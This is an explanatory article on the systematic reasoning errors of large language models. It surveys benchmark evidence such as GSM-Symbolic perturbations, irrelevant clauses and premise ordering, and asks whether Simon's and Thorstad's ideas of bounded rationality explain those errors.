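# Systematic reasoning failures of large language models: the evidence, and whether it shows bounded rationality

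## What counts as a systematic reasoning failure

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of writing to continue text. Some of its mistakes are random, but others recur in a predictable direction or under a predictable condition, and these are systematic failures. Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Some think they show that the models only imitate reasoning. Others borrow the idea of bounded rationality from economics and philosophy, and suspect that many of the errors are what sensible reasoning produces when time and information are limited.

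The reasoning failures of large language models need explaining because the models are not simply weak. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof fills roughly 17 million lines of code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop a widely used proof-checking language and its mathematical library, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

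Four months earlier, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) had tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Models do worst on pictures, but they also occasionally get elementary questions in plain text wrong, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam*.

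### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

Picking each token usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. The temperature setting controls how much chance. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and its only rival 0.2. The rival is picked one time in five at a temperature of 1, and about one time in eight at 0.7. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so an unlucky pick early on can change the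 rest of the answer. Careful testers allow for this variation. For example, SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of more than 200 everyday and trick questions, uses a temperature of 0.7 for most models and reports the average of five runs.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Users found that telling a model to think step by step often produced better answers. The steps can help because every token the model writes is input for the tokens that follow, so a written sum is available to the next line in a way that an unwritten sum may not be. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, that this process is "still just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". That is right as a description of the mechanism, but it leaves open whether the steps contribute to the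 answer.

Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A model's reasoning effort is how much it writes, and so how much computation it uses. Users set it by choosing a named level, such as "high", "xhigh" or "max", or by capping the number of tokens.

How to interpret a model's failure depends partly on how much reasoning the model was allowed to do. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated environments for testing AI agents on scientific discovery, a model called Flash ran at default effort with a cap of 16,384 tokens per call, and the cap cut off 27% of its decisions. Most of its failures still ended in a definite wrong answer, but the paper warns that under such a budget, the way a run ends does not show whether it failed because of a reasoning error or truncation. In a small pilot on the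 hardest tier, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 tasks at "xhigh" effort, while Flash solved 32. The whole gap can't be attributed to Sol being the better model, because Sol also had more room to reason and ran in a different harness, the term van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use in *Agentic Large Language Models* for the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts and calls its tools.

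### Wrong answers, unstable answers and bad routes

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does the brother have? The answer is five, since Alice is his sister too. A survey of such failures includes a model's reply that gives the wrong answer, four, along with a claim to have double-checked the reasoning and found no mistakes.

An unstable answer is right on one occasion and wrong on another when nothing relevant has changed. In an example from the same survey, a model was told that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years, and it correctly answered that Jessica is now 24. It failed when the experimenters added the irrelevant fact that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. Sampling alone can also make answers unstable, even when the wording is identical.

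A reasoning failure is hardest to spot when the final answer is correct. Asked for the acceleration of a thrown teddy bear at the top of its flight, ChatGPT correctly answered 9.8 metres per second squared downward, but explained that the bear experiences no net force at that point. A body with no net force on it does not accelerate, so the explanation contradicts the answer. The response would still get full marks on a test graded only by final answers, and there is no reason to expect the same reasoning to produce a correct answer next time.

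### Why one mistake is not enough

A single striking error, like those shared on social media, cannot show that a failure is systematic. Suppose a model solves problems like Jessica's 80% of the time, with or without an added irrelevant sentence. If someone asks it each version once, the chance that it gets the original right and the altered version wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Someone who tries a hundred such pairs will find about sixteen in which the added sentence seems to cause an error, even though it has no effect.

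Running each version many times fixes this. With twenty runs of each, the imaginary model would score about 16 out of 20 on both. A model that scored 16 on the original and 5 on the altered version would have a real problem with the added sentence. The original version is needed for comparison, because a 5 on the altered version alone might only mean that the model is bad at problems about ages. Twenty runs of one problem show only how the model handles that problem, so a claim about irrelevant sentences in general requires testing many problems.

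Errors can also be systematic in their direction. In one experiment, two people each spend nine hours on home maintenance. Models tend to answer "more" when asked whether the second person spends *more* time than the first, and "less" when asked whether that person spends *less*. Random errors would not follow the wording of the question.

A fair comparison between versions of a problem keeps its structure and difficulty the same. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, vary simple problems this way, and the performance of reasoning models still fluctuates across the versions, though less than that of older models. A change that makes a problem ambiguous makes the comparison unfair, because a different answer may then be reasonable. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that one well-known drop in scores shrank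 sharply after such items were removed.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or near copies of them in a model's training data, also distorts comparisons between published and altered versions of a problem. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, think it is probably part of the reason scores on public tests are approaching the maximum, alongside real improvement. If a model has in effect memorised the published version of a problem, it will score lower on a fresh version even when the change is harmless. The drop is then evidence that the original score was too high, but only weak evidence that the change confused the model.

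These precautions all rest on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is how that ability shows on one occasion under particular conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of two students. One passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and the other knows it but fails from anxiety. Researchers readily suspect that a language model with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but the paper argues that they seldom consider whether a model with a bad score might have it. Psychologists consider both possibilities when they test people.

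It is less clear where to look for a model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes looking at the probabilities a model assigns to text, and counts its replies to prompts as performance. This suits grammar, where one can check whether a model gives a well-formed sentence a higher probability than a malformed one. It is less suited to long reasoning, because much of what a reasoning model can do depends on the intermediate steps it writes.

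### A survey and its categories

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), the broadest survey of the field, counts as a failure any case where responses "significantly diverge from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". This broad definition includes factual errors caused by gaps in a model's training data and slips that never happen again. Systematic failures are a narrower class, and not every example in the survey has been shown to belong to it.

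Song and colleagues sort failures along two axes. One is the kind of reasoning involved:

- *Embodied* reasoning concerns the physical world, and ideally involves acting in it. Told that a house is inside an electric bulb and asked whether the bulb is bigger than the house, models answered no, just as they had (correctly) when the bulb was in the house.
- *Informal* reasoning covers everyday intuitive judgment, including judgment about other people. Mary picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside. Models correctly state that she is unaware of the mould, then often predict that she will report it instead of paying.
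- *Formal* reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code. One model could calculate tangents in a right-angled triangle and knew that the tangent of 90° does not exist. Asked for the tangent of the triangle's right angle, it gave 24/7.

The other axis is the type of failure:

- *Fundamental* failures are usually intrinsic to the architecture, the basic design of the network, and show up across many tasks. The standard example is the reversal curse: GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.
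- *Application-specific* failures belong to a particular domain. A team of AI agents repairing software found that a package was unavailable, switched to another, and later went back to the missing one.
- *Robustness* failures are unstable answers under small changes. Renaming a function from "remove_lowercase" to "removeLowercase" was enough to turn a correct program into a wrong one.

The categories on the survey's second axis overlap, although its appendix describes those on each axis as mutually exclusive. The main text classes cognitive biases (systematic departures of judgment from a standard of correct reasoning) as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness problems, and it gives social reasoning a similar double label. The categories overlap because they describe different aspects of a failure. "Fundamental" is a claim about its cause, "application-specific" is about how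 far it spreads, and "robustness" describes what a tester saw. Instability is fairly easy to demonstrate, but showing that the architecture causes it takes much more evidence.

### Do the "fundamental" failures persist?

If a failure is fundamental to the architecture, new models of the same design should keep making it. The survey tests this prediction only weakly, because most of its evidence is old. Its worked examples feature GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, and a first version, *A Survey on Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2025), appeared at a workshop in the summer of 2025. The survey cites some results on early reasoning models, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluations "predominantly address traditional LLMs" and call for work on whether newer methods remove the known failures.

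Some of these failures have diminished. SimpleBench covers reasoning about space and time, social intelligence and trick wording, all areas where the survey finds failures. Its team used to state on the benchmark's website that people without special training, who averaged 83.7% in a sample of nine, outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since struck the sentence out.

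Counting has held up better as an example. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 failed to work out whether the string 11000 contains an even or odd number of ones. But the paper uses a strict measure, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors, so one error on a short string is enough to set the score. The result shows that the model is unreliable on a trivial task, but not that it cannot count.

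The embodied category has the best current support. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a test of agents that must search and inspect their surroundings, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed most episodes. But they performed the physical skills reliably when the testers gave them the hidden information. Most failures came from not gathering the evidence or from making bad decisions based on it. The survey attributes many embodied failures to a lack of physical grounding, which fits this pattern only loosely.

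So the prediction has a mixed record, partly because Song and colleagues apply the label "fundamental" to limits that come from training as well as from architecture. For example, they trace the reversal curse mainly to training models to predict text in one direction, and the remedies they list mostly rewrite the training data so that facts appear in both orders. A failure that better data can fix may be hard to remove, but the network's design doesn't make it permanent.

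Song's conclusion is more cautious than the label suggests. He told Live Science that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures" and that human-level reasoning may also need new architectures and better models of the world. Scaling means training larger models on more data. The progress of 2026 does not refute his view, since developers changed much more than size. Gary Marcus goes further in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, citing the survey as proof that the latest systems, including reasoning models, still have major problems everywhere. Marcus, who discloses that Goodman once worked with him at a start-up, may be right about some of those systems, but a survey that draws mainly on older models cannot prove it.

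## What bounded rationality says about error

An error can recur because the method behind it takes little effort and usually works, though Song and Marcus both treat a recurring error as a sign that a model lacks something. A shopkeeper who checks only large banknotes for forgeries will keep accepting forged notes of small value, but this may still be a sensible way to run the shop. Bounded rationality is the view that what it is rational to do or think depends on the reasoner's limits and on the time and effort that thinking takes. It began as a theory of human choice, decades before language models existed.

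### Good enough

Traditional economic theory assumed a decision-maker who knows the options, foresees the outcome of each and calculates which is best. Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power real organisms have.

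One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. A seller who is offered $16,000 first accepts it and never gets to compare it with a later offer of $25,000. The acceptable price, which Simon calls the aspiration level, rises when good offers come easily and falls when they don't. Simon later gave the name satisficing to this strategy of stopping at the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

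Simon derives the ideal acceptance price. On any given day, it equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well from then on. Calculating it requires nearly complete information about the offers likely to arrive on every later day. Simon's realistic seller instead starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. Simon cut the number to fewer than 100 in each of two positions by looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one.

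If good reasoners often stop short of the best answer, the answer alone is a poor guide to how well they reasoned. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) therefore separates two standards. Behaviour is *substantively* rational when it suits the person's goals in the circumstances, and *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, someone looking for the shortest round trip through twenty cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from, and the number grows rapidly as cities are added. Simon thought that a theory of rationality for such problems must explain how to find good solutions efficiently. By the procedural standard, someone who settles on a route slightly longer than the shortest may still have reasoned well.

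How well a procedure works also depends on where someone uses it. In *Invariants of Human Behavior*, Simon (1990) argued that rational behaviour depends on both the reasoner's computing ability and the structure of the environment, which he compared to the two blades of a pair of scissors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the environment's role with birds. When many insects are on plants and few are flying, a bird that picks them off leaves will do better than one that catches them in the air.

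### Thorstad's five theses

Simon wrote mainly about choices. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applies the same ideas to epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, and sums them up in five theses.

The first is that bounds matter. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could. Thorstad thinks the same is true of mental effort. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under the standard theory of rational belief, the bettor ought to compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize.

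This thesis has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible kinds of assessment, so the bettor who guesses falls short of an ideal thinker but does well for a limited one. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, and it already takes human limits into account, so a bettor who guesses sensibly does not fall short at all. Thorstad leans towards the strong reading but leaves the weak one open.

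Thorstad's next thesis follows Simon in turning to the procedures people use to reason. Many theories of belief require people to change their minds as soon as they get evidence that should change them. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski argues that a realistic theory would allow a delay that depends on how long it is reasonable to think about the evidence, so we have to judge the procedure before we judge the belief.

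This thesis too has two readings. A juror might weigh a long trial's testimony by a sensible method and still end up with two beliefs that subtly contradict each other. On the *indirect* reading, which was Simon's, whether a belief is rational depends on the procedure that produced it, so both of the juror's beliefs are rational. On the *direct* reading, beliefs and procedures are judged separately, so the juror's beliefs may be irrational even though the juror reasoned well. Thorstad adopts the direct reading because it is the weaker claim. It also suits the study of wrong answers, since a critic can call an answer wrong without yet calling the reasoning bad.

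The third thesis is that the procedures it is rational to use are often heuristics, shortcuts that use only part of the evidence or draw only some of the conclusions it supports. The effort a heuristic saves may be worth more than the accuracy it loses, or the reasoner may be unable to carry out the full method. Sometimes a heuristic is also more accurate, because a complicated rule fitted to a few cases picks up accidental features of those cases. The psychologist Robin Dawes predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love, giving both rates equal weight. Only two of thirty happy couples argued more than they made love, while all twelve unhappy couples did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equal-weight rules commonly beat rules with carefully fitted weights on small data sets.

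The fourth thesis, ecological rationality, holds that a method is rational or irrational relative to an environment. Dawes's rule, for example, would be useless for couples who live on different continents. Thorstad argues that finding laboratory conditions under which a heuristic performs poorly proves little, because such conditions are easy to find. Critics have to show that the heuristic often fails in the conditions for which its defenders propose it.

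Together these claims support the last thesis, vindicatory epistemology, the programme of showing that many apparent irrationalities come from using limited resources rationally. Thorstad, who has since extended the programme to language models, illustrates it with a distant tree that, on the evidence, is 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch. The best answer is always "pine", but people in such tasks tend to say "pine" about 70% of the time and "birch" about 30%, which psychologists call matching bias.

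Thorstad's explanation is that people judge by drawing samples from what they know instead of surveying all of it. Someone who draws one sample and reports it will say "pine" 70% of the time. Taking the majority of three samples raises this to 78%, and the majority of five raises it to 84%. If time is short enough, drawing only one sample may be rational, which would make the bias a by-product of a rational procedure.

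Saving effort doesn't easily explain every case of matching. Simon describes an experiment in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence where 70% of the symbols are X. People guess X about 70% of the time, and the only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists. Guessing this way is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always guessing X is right 70% of the time. Always guessing X would also take less effort, since it requires no thought once someone has noticed that X is more common. Simon's explanation is that people look for a pattern in the sequence, a habit that works well when there are patterns to find but badly when the sequence is random.

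The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If people match because they draw too few samples, more time should reduce the bias. If they match because they are looking for patterns, more time might only lead them to more elaborate patterns. Researchers therefore need to find out which procedure produced an error, not just show that some rational procedure could have.

### Putting a price on thinking

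So far "worth the effort" has been a loose phrase. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make it precise. Among the methods a reasoner is able to use, the resource-rational one has the highest net value:

net value = expected value of the result − expected cost of the method

"Expected" means averaged over the problems the reasoner faces, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula therefore includes both of Simon's blades. The reasoner's abilities determine which methods are available and how much effort they take, and the environment determines how well they work.

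Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer 90% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, while a full method gives the right answer 99% of the time and takes 20. If a right answer is worth V units of effort and a wrong one is worth nothing, the shortcut has a net value of 0.90V − 1 and the full method 0.99V − 20. The full method is better only when 0.09V is greater than 19, so V must be above about 211.

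| Value of a right answer | Net value of the shortcut | Net value of the full method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 79 |
| 211 | about 189 | about 189 |
| 1,000 | 899 | 970 |

A reasoner should therefore use the shortcut at a value of 100 and accept ten errors in every hundred problems, nine more than necessary. The nine extra errors will probably be systematic, because a shortcut tends to fail on the same kind of problem each time.

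Now suppose that 5% of problems are of an unusual kind on which the shortcut is right only half the time, and that the reasoner can't tell them apart from the rest. The shortcut's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If a right answer is worth 100, the shortcut's net value is 87, compared with 79 for the full method. A tester who used only the unusual problems would see the reasoner fail half of them, even though it had chosen the better method for the mixture it faces. If the reasoner could recognise the unusual problems with little effort, it would do better to use the full method on them, because on those problems the full method has the higher net value whenever a right answer is worth more than about 39.

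The same subtraction can also determine how long to think. In the simulations of *Pause before action* (2025), the benefit of thinking rose and then levelled off while the penalty for thinking kept growing, so the net benefit peaked and then declined. Stopping at the peak gives up any small improvement in accuracy from further thought.

According to *Embodied Heuristics*, economists reinterpreted Simon's bounded rationality as "optimization under constraints", which was not what he meant. Simon did consider subtracting the cost of search from the payoff in 1955, but his central argument was that an organism does not generally know these costs. Defenders of the formula can answer that it is a standard for an outside observer to apply and that the reasoner need not calculate anything, but they then have to explain how the reasoner came to use a good method.

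Their explanation is often that evolution or learning has tuned the mind to its environment. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem evolution would have to solve to do this is itself intractable, which means roughly that no feasible process can solve it in general. Evolution may still have found many good methods, but we can't assume that a mind uses the best method its resources allow. The same caution applies to a model that learned its methods in training.

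### Objections

In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality* (2020), the philosopher Matteo Colombo finds the case for using the formula as a tool for studying the mind convincing, but not the case for treating it as a standard of how people ought to reason. Other critics doubt that any form of bounded rationality can supply a proper standard. Thorstad replies to two of them, Jennifer Carr and Robert Pasnau, and to the charges that such theories are too conventional or too sensitive to context.

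A rule is conventional when a different one would have served just as well if everyone had adopted it, like driving on the left. Carr bases the charge of conventionality on Sinan Dogramaci's theory that people call each other irrational to get everyone to follow the same set of rules for forming beliefs. Sharing rules makes it easier to trust what others report. Many different sets would serve this purpose, and limited minds have to pick a small one, so the choice is partly arbitrary. Thorstad answers that bounded rationality doesn't depend on Dogramaci's theory and can be combined with a goal that is not a convention, such as having accurate beliefs. A shared convention, as Carr understands it, also makes no allowance for individual ability, whereas bounded rationality may require more thought from someone who thinks faster.

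The charge of context-sensitivity is harder to answer, because it requires saying which limits can excuse errors. Carr points out that slow processing and limited memory seem to excuse them, while unreliable heuristics and an inflated opinion of one's own driving do not, and sees no principled way to separate the two groups. Thorstad counts only limits of cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across different kinds of task. These include the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs it holds at the moment. On this view, overconfident drivers have no excuse, because their architecture would have let them reach a humbler conclusion.

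This line is harder to apply to a language model. Training sets the network's numerical weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. A bad habit learned in training is therefore as constant as the network's size, and might seem to count as architecture. Thorstad's discussion of unreliable heuristics suggests a way to tell the two apart. If the same model can follow a better strategy, for instance when a user words the question differently, then its architecture allows that strategy and the habit doesn't excuse the error.

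Pasnau would begin with the most perfect state of knowledge that beings like us could reach, and then ask how much of it to expect from ordinary people. Thorstad objects that this approach is a poor guide to shortcuts. People can survey most of what they remember about trees, so the perfect state might involve surveying nearly all of it. A judgment from a single sample is about as far from that as possible, even when there is time for only one. Thorstad prefers to start from a standard that applies directly to methods, such as using the most reliable one available in the situation.

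These replies defend the theory's coherence, but in practice someone who is free to choose the costs can still excuse almost any error. In the example above, a reasoner who uses the shortcut when a right answer is worth 1,000 is making a mistake, since the full method has a net value of 970 and the shortcut has 899. A defender could respond that the full method must really cost this reasoner 100 units instead of 20, which lowers its net value to 890 and makes the shortcut look rational again. Any cost above 91 units would have the same effect.

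Changing the assumed goal or environment can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists respecifying the problem among the traditional responses when behaviour doesn't match a rational analysis. This is reasonable if the new specification leads to predictions that someone then tests, but it explains nothing if it only fits the error that prompted it. The best protection against this is to measure the resources that reasoning uses before looking at the errors. That is easier in one respect with language models than with people, because testers can count the tokens a model writes.

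### Four questions for the evidence

The four questions below are one interpretation of what evidence the theory of bounded rationality requires to tell a rational shortcut from a defect. Neither Simon nor Thorstad offers a checklist for this.

1. *Do errors shrink or change form as effort grows?* If an error comes from saving effort, it should become rarer when the system can afford more, as matching does when people draw more samples. A change of form is also informative. A system that stops guessing and starts running out of room halfway through a correct method has run into a different limit. An error that stays the same at every level of effort needs another explanation.

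2. *Does the shortcut work on the problems the system normally meets?* A test built entirely from unusual problems can't settle this, as the example with the 5% shows. It takes evidence about ordinary use, including how often the unusual problems turn up and how much damage the errors do.

3. *Does the system spend effort where it pays?* A rational reasoner thinks longer when there is more to gain. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) found this pattern in people: players' thinking times tracked the benefit of further thought and also took account of what the time cost them. A system that thinks at length about trivial questions and hurries through difficult ones is wasting its resources, however limited they are.

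4. *Was a better method available at an acceptable cost?* Having limits does not make every shortcut a good one. Simon himself warned that the approximations organisms use "may not be the best", even for the amount of computation they can handle. If a small change in instructions removes an error without making the answer longer, the system had a better method within reach and did not use it.

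## Experiments that change the wording of a problem

To test whether a model's success depends on the wording of a problem, researchers change the wording, keep the method of solution the same and compare the scores. They may change the names, the numbers, the order of the sentences or a detail that doesn't matter. A school problem about kiwis, for example, could come in three versions:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
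|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 30 kiwis on Friday and 41 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 131 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, with the added remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |

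All three versions require doubling Friday's number and then adding up the three days. Someone who knows the method should do about equally well on each. If a model does much worse on one version, its success depends partly on surface form, meaning the particular words and numbers in the problem. The drop doesn't show why the model failed. It might have memorised the original, made an arithmetic mistake or misread the remark about size.

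Scores on the original and changed versions of a problem can't be compared fairly if the change adds work. For example, a problem might ask for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which is $31. A version with a third rate and a discount needs more steps, so a model may score lower on it only because that version is harder.

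### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test of more than 8,000 school word problems, and turned each one into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in every template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems, and tried them on 25 models. They also made a set called GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to each problem. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

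| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Changing only the names in a problem lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that contamination had inflated some of the original scores. As a broader explanation, they proposed that the models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

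Most of the drops in the middle column are small enough that chance could explain them. If a model can solve 80% of problems of this kind, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 points, so it will score between 72 and 88 about 95% of the time. Gemma2-9b's score of 87 on the original problems is just within the range expected for a model whose true rate is 79%.

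ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applies this reasoning to 25 models. Only three did significantly worse on the new versions when tested individually (luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty), and one did significantly better. The combined results for all 25 are weak evidence of a real decline.

Because only each model's total scores were available, that analysis had to treat the original problems and the new versions as unrelated samples. Every new version shares a template with an original, and a comparison that uses this link can detect smaller effects. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and used a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. They found a significant change in eight. If the new versions made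 no difference to any model, about one in twenty would show a significant change by luck. Eight is more than luck would plausibly explain, but far from the uniform decline that made the original paper famous.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner who solves a problem will always solve it with the names changed too, so chance should play no part. Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard, but people don't quite meet it either, since they sometimes miscopy a number or forget to carry a one. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant this but believe that such slips are very rare on school problems, especially for someone working on paper. If they are right, Gemma2-9b is less reliable than a careful person, but that is far from showing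 that it doesn't reason.

The new numbers also tend to be larger. In one of the original problems, a child has 62 toys. The template for it picks a total between 100 and 500, so it could never generate the original problem. ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the originals. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, although the estimate rests on a single template.

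Arithmetic errors explain less of the drop for Gemma2-9b. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in its written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four calculations and one mistake spoils it, the model would get 95.7% of answers right on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions. This difference accounts for a little over 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

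Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers had grown across the whole set. When they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then looked for causes by changing the worked examples that models see before each problem:

- Phi-2 kept its drop when the examples used ordinary prose, but lost it when they showed how to write a short program and leave the sums to the computer. Its trouble was probably arithmetic.
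- Gemma-2b lost its drop when the examples began by listing the given quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral had a drop only with the original examples, and large numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except learned patterns.

These are inferences from behaviour, and nobody looked inside the networks to check them. They still make a single explanation for all the models unlikely, because similar drops seem to have come from different weaknesses. Only the last of the three fits the idea that a model replays its training data.

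All 20 models are small, with fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent. Even in 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy barely dropped. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, treats problems whose numbers were changed as too easy to tell current models apart.

### An irrelevant clause

Chance cannot explain the drops in the last column of the table, where the problems included an irrelevant clause. GPT-4o's score fell by more than 30 points, and ICLR Blogposts found the drop significant for all 25 models. In the kiwi problem, OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause made little difference to several models, though it helped some of the weaker ones a good deal.

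Whether these answers are mistakes depends on how a reader would understand the clause, and two of the published examples differ in this respect. In one, a shopper buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, and the problem is to work out how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is clearly wrong, because the listed prices are today's and he is paying today.

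In the other example, the problem is to find how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both of OpenAI's o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation seem relevant to the answer, and a student might well ask the teacher what it is for.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested how much this matters. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the paper used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, which yielded 945 usable problems. For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the drop was about as large as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and kept only those it judged truly irrelevant, such as a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. It rejected clauses such as a remark that three of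 a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". On the remaining 117 problems, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and was not significant for any model.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the original study also tested that model. Its drop disappeared when the clauses changed, so progress since 2024 cannot be the reason. However, a model filtered the clauses and may have kept those that models easily ignore. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, often disagreed with GPT-5.5 and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drop was not significant with its selection either. With only 117 problems, the test would detect an effect of 30 points but might not detect one of a few points.

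The numbers in a school problem are usually meant to be used, so a habit of using every number works well on ordinary problems and is plausibly an example of a method that suits its environment. The answer of $261.90 is still an error, because the wording of that question is unambiguous. Neither study tested people on its problems, so it is unclear how many of the ambiguous clauses would have misled them too.

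### The same facts in a different order

Reordering the sentences of a problem avoids two of these difficulties, since it adds no larger numbers and no new information. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built logic puzzles from made-up words. A puzzle lists some facts, such as "Alice is fum", and some rules, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asks the model to prove a conclusion. A proof counts as correct only if every step is valid. These are the scores on 200 puzzles that each need twelve rules:

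| Model | Rules in the order of the proof | Rules shuffled | Rules in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

With 200 puzzles in each condition, GPT-4-turbo's loss of 14.5 points is nearly five times the standard deviation expected from chance. Chen and colleagues observed that models tend to use the rules in the order they appear. When the next rule needs a fact that hasn't been proved yet, the model often makes it up. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of puzzles when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them, and in 30% when that order was reversed.

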